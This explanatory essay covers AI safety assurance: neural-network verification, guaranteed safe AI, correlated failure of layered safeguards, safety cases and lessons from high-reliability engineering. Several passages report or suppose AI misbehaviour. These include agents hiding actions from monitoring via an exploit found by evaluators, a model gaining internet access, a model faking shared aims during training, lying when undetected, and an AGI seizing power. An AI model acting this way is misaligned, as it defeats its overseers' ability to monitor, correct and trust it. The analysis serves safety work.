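For a neural network, formal verification proves that no input in a defined set produces an output in a defined set of bad outputs. If $f$ is the network, $X$ the set of inputs and $B$ the set of bad outputs, the statement to prove is

$$f(x)\notin B\quad\text{for every }x\in X.$$

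There are usually far too many inputs to try, so a verification program calculates limits on what each part of the network can produce. Take a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1),\qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

The claim is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The program then splits the problem into two cases. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, then $h_2$ is zero and $y$ is at most 1. If $x_1$ is smaller, then $h_1$ is zero and $y$ is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the claim is true.

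Each hidden unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$, although good programs rule out most of them in large groups. In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved several properties of networks of this size, which were prototypes for a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. By the mid-2020s, the best programs could verify image classifiers with millions of parameters, but mostly for tiny changes to the pixels of a single image. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

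A much faster program would not help the bank prove that its assistant is honest, because the bank would still have to define mathematically every way of asking about a fee and every misleading answer. A wrong number is far easier to define, so the bank can instead try to prove that its small quote-checking program blocks any number that differs from the fee table.

Another approach is to replace the network with something easier to verify. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which a network had learned to add numbers. Software analyzed the network and wrote ordinary code for the same algorithm, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. This approach works only if the network has learned an algorithm that can be written as readable code, and it is unclear whether a skill such as giving medical advice could be written that way.

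### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI" as a way to extend proofs from software to its effects on the world. It has three parts. A safety specification defines mathematically what must not happen. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world. A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the actions meet the specification, or that the chance of a violation is below a stated limit.

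For example, an AI system might propose a DNA sequence for a machine to make. The world model would predict what the sequence could do, and the machine would make it only if the verifier proved that the risk of harm was low enough. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the AI could supply both the sequence and the proof, and a small trusted program could check them without anyone needing to trust the AI.

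One objection is that the world model may be wrong. If the proof limits the chance of harm to $b$, and there is a chance $e$ that the model leaves out something important, then

$$P(\text{harm})\le b+e.$$

So if there is a 1% chance of such an omission, a proven limit of one in a million supports an overall limit of only about 1%.

The forum post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to illustrate the gap between verified software and a safe landing. Its engineers used formal verification to guarantee that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. They could not guarantee that a transistor would work or that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have lowered the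 failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

Biology is harder to model than a landing. According to the same post, one of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm. A model of the body would also need data on its initial state. When Google researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain in 2024, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likens the advances needed in biology to a thousand years of progress.

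The specification is also a problem, because "do no harm" is not a mathematical statement. The post gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where a user will post its answer or who will read it.

A commenter replied that the post attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. Their examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA machine that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. The specifications for these are short, and the world model has to describe little more than the machine. Supporters of the approach add that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify.

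This is a good answer for the machines it describes, but a DNA machine that blocks a list of known pathogens will still make a new virus that isn't on the list. The safety that the narrower proofs can provide depends on how many dangers have to pass through a point where a simple rule would stop them. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also argues that verified tools would be too uncompetitive to replace generally capable AI. *Provably Safe AI* proposes to remedy this with a legal ban on highly capable AI that lacks quantitative safety limits, and compares this ban to the rules for medicines. But the limits for medicines come from trials on samples of patients, so the comparison supports requiring numerical limits more than requiring proofs.

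### Two safeguards and a shared cause

If no single safeguard is good enough, a developer can add a second. Suppose each of two safeguards misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same answer once in

$$1{,}000\times1{,}000=1{,}000{,}000$$

cases. This multiplication is the main attraction of layered safeguards, and it is only valid if the failures are independent. A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards at once for one shared reason. If $q$ is each safeguard's failure rate and a shared cause accounts for a share $\beta$ of its failures, both fail at a rate of about

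$$\beta q+\big[(1-\beta)q\big]^2.$$

| Share of failures with a shared cause | Both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The bank's assistant reads fees from a table, and a separate program checks each quote against the same table. If an employee enters $20 in the table instead of $30, the assistant quotes the wrong fee and the program approves it. Checking quotes against a second table kept by another department would catch this mistake, but not an error in a memo that both departments copied.

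Safeguards can also fail together without any single event that disables both. Suppose 1% of dangerous answers are so well disguised that each safeguard has a 10% chance of missing them, and both safeguards catch all the others. Each then misses one dangerous answer in 1,000 overall, but both miss one in 10,000. In general, if $\theta$ is the chance that either safeguard misses a particular answer,

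$$P(\text{both miss})=\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the probability that both safeguards would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is added because some answers are harder to catch than others, and the same answers are hard for both safeguards to catch.

The best-known evidence on this comes from an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli summarise. They ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs, and the average version failed on 0.07% of them. If every version had failed independently at that rate, two or more would have failed together on about 170 inputs. The actual number was much greater, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. This is probably because different programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Other researchers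 disputed how much the experiment proved, but later experiments confirmed its result.

Those programs failed often enough for researchers to count the joint failures. Butler and Finelli argued that this is impossible at the rates that aircraft require. They considered three programs that vote, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each program fails on one input in a million, independence gives a failure rate of

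$$3p^2-2p^3\approx3\times10^{-12}$$

per input. At one input a second, the system would fail in about one hour in 100 million. Without the assumption of independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

Testing is unlikely to reveal the difference. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two programs fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low. To avoid this error, they would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system as if it had no layers.

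AI developers are better placed in one respect, because they can run millions of dangerous answers through two safeguards in a short time. Three million without a joint miss would bound the joint failure rate at about one in a million for answers of that kind. But the dangerous answers have to be identified first. If developers use another language model to label them, it may miss the same well-disguised answers as the safeguards, and those joint failures will not be counted.

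A capable model can itself be the shared cause of failure in several safeguards, since a model skilled enough to find a flaw in its isolation may also find one in the monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that an incident in July showed why the company should not rely on isolation alone, and that it now also monitors its most advanced models in most settings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every such flaw that affected its safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

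Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to alignment techniques, which are methods of making a model behave as people intend. Ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai judged seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail.

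Three of these techniques are relatively cheap to add to current models. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another on ratings by an AI system, and the third on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai concluded that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

- The model's abilities become very great or grow in a sudden jump.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
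- Narrow training on faulty examples makes it misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not extend to new situations.

Adding the second and third techniques therefore protects a developer less than one might expect from the number of techniques. A more promising pair combines debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with changes to the model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Early pretence by the model might defeat the internal changes, but debate could expose it. The internal changes could also help in several conditions where debate might fail. Both techniques still depend on good behaviour extending beyond training.

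Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. It rests on their reading of the literature, and two techniques vulnerable to the same condition do not necessarily fail on the same occasions. A developer can use the analysis to look for shared weaknesses but not to calculate a joint failure rate.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

Proofs, test results and safeguards each support part of a safety claim, and someone has to show that the parts fit together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A small part of the bank's case might look like this:

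| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Every fee that the assistant quotes is the bank's official fee. |
| Argument | A program blocks any quote that differs from the fee table, and the table contains the official fees. |
| Evidence | A proof about the program, the load test up to 600 customers, and a monthly audit of the table. |
| Doubt | The assistant may write "about thirty dollars", which the program doesn't recognise as a quote. |

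Bloomfield and Rushby treat doubts as a formal part of the case. The bank must either answer each doubt or openly accept the risk that remains. Here it could make the program block spelled-out amounts too, and test that change. The answered doubts stay in the record so a later reviewer with the same worry can see how the bank dealt with it.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want the lower claims in the argument to guarantee the higher one. The bank needs the claim that at most one answer in 100,000 is dishonest. Inferring this from the measurement, which found no discrepancy in 300,000 pairs of answers, relies on the rule of three and all its assumptions. A reviewer should then ask how much each piece of evidence adds to the case, and whether it would support the opposite claim equally well. A passed honesty test would do so if the model lies only when it expects to escape detection.

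The case comes last in the process that Bloomfield and Rushby describe for systems such as an aircraft's autopilot.

| Step | What engineers do | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the surroundings, including people and other systems | Who will use the assistant, and what can it access? |
| 2. System requirements | State what the system should achieve | Which questions should it answer? |
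| 3. Hazard analysis | Look for circumstances that could lead to harm | How could a customer lose money? |
| 4. Safety requirements | Set constraints and acceptable failure rates | How many wrong quotes are tolerable? |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the constraints deal with every hazard | Do they cover a fee that the assistant leaves out? |
| 6. System specification | Describe how the system will work | Which part writes a quote, and which part checks it? |
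| 7. Implementation and verification | Build the system and show that it meets the safety requirements | Does every quote go through the check? |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue that the other steps justify the main safety claim | Would a sceptical regulator accept the argument? |

Engineers repeat the early steps as the design changes, because a safeguard can create a new hazard. For example, a program that withholds doubtful quotes could leave a customer without an answer on the last day they can close an account for free.

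According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification (step 7). They trace accidents to failures in validating requirements (step 5), and sometimes in earlier steps, and give the 737 MAX as a typical example. They don't list the accidents, and presumably mean those caused by aircraft systems rather than, say, by pilot error.

This is why they criticize guaranteed safe AI. They say the proposal covers steps 1, 4 and 7 but leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall case, which they consider the most important and error-prone parts. But verification may have such a good record in aviation because engineers understand the software they are checking. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that steps 6 and 7 are difficult for machine learning, so the aviation record is no reason to neglect verification in AI. The developer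 of a general-purpose model also can't complete the first five steps, because it doesn't know how each customer will use the model, so the bank has to do that work itself.

Developers usually discuss safety cases when releasing a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying them earlier. The company wrote that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved.

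Training needs its own safety case because a model that uses tools can do harm before release. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models that month after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing the proposal.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted the plan would be enough but thought carrying it out in full would be a great improvement. By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. The reviewers it named were its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. In aviation, by contrast,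 a regulator decides whether an airliner may carry passengers, and it has less to lose from a delay than the manufacturer does.

### Whether engineering practice carries over

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued for years that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields. In posts from 2021 and 2022, he called the wholesale rejection of these practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. He wanted developers to write a specification with hundreds of pages on how a system should behave in each area of use and what error rates are acceptable. He worries that AI could cause a global catastrophe, and believes ordinary good practice would be enough to prevent it.

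The 2026 forum post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is a reply to him. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. The post's author once worked at an engineering firm that built missile guidance systems and part of a space probe, and admires its methods. The two disagree about whether AI meets the conditions that make those methods work.

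| What engineers rely on | A road bridge | The bank's fee assistant | An AGI that founds and runs a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known specification | Carry a stated load in a stated wind | Quote the fee in the table | Nobody can say in advance what it should do each day |
| An understood mechanism | Steel and joints | The checking program, but not the model | Nobody understands it well enough to predict its decisions |
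| A bounded environment | Known ranges of traffic and weather | Typed questions about fees | A world that it may help to change |
| Experience of failures | Many earlier bridges | Other chatbots | None at first, and the first failure could be irreversible |

**Specification.** The post notes that nobody gave Jeff Bezos a specification for Amazon in 1994. Amazon's later cloud computing business did not yet exist even as an idea, and an AGI would be valuable because it could invent such things. The post also argues that a specification listing only what the system must not do, such as break the law, would fail because a clever system would find loopholes in any list, however long. If the system reliably followed the spirit of its rules, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would be enough. One commenter noted that developers already write long specifications for today's chatbots, and another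 said that these work fairly well. Achiam's proposal is therefore much more persuasive for the bank's assistant than for an AGI.

High-reliability engineers build models that predict a system's performance from the properties of its parts. Their tests produce large amounts of data to compare with the predictions, because a mismatch can expose something the models left out. A pass-or-fail test of a language model gives much less opportunity to find such omissions, and no theory predicts a language model's honesty from its weights.

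Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, agree that nobody knows exactly how these models work, but they would treat the model as an untrusted part and base assurance on the system around it, using external checks, separation between parts and designs that fail safely. They argue that engineers should aim to use AI safely instead of trying to make the AI itself safe. This works best where an ordinary program can check the result, such as the amount of a fee. Some checks, such as whether a camera image contains a pedestrian, also need AI and may share the weaknesses of the system they check.

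A commenter on the forum post suggested that if 99.9% of a large group of AI systems were aligned, the group might be reliable despite a few unreliable members, much as institutions cope with unreliable people. That could work if the systems had different weaknesses, but copies of one model tend to fail in the same situations.

**Environment.** Another commenter proposed starting with narrow targets, such as a 99.99% success rate against certain attacks on a single reply. The author compared this to engineering a car that is reliable only on a dry indoor track below ten kilometres an hour. This is better than nothing, but engineers need to understand the car deeply to predict how it will handle at high speed in cold rain. The bank can restrict its assistant to typed questions about fees, but a developer whose product is meant to work anywhere cannot narrow its use in this way.

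The first AGI able to seize lasting power would have to behave well on the first attempt. An optimist might expect AI developers to learn from failures and near misses as their systems gradually improve, as other engineers do. The author compares this to testing a large nuclear weapon that someone fears could ignite the atmosphere. Setting off a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, gives no assurance about the full-sized one. The author's former colleagues succeeded at something similar when their part of the Parker Solar Probe worked the first time it entered the sun's outer atmosphere, where nobody could have tested it beforehand.

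The post therefore rejects Achiam's specification but not the engineering standard behind it. It calls these practices the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time in a very new situation. It also admits that its author has no idea how to apply them to AGI, and blames OpenAI and its competitors for racing to build AGI anyway.
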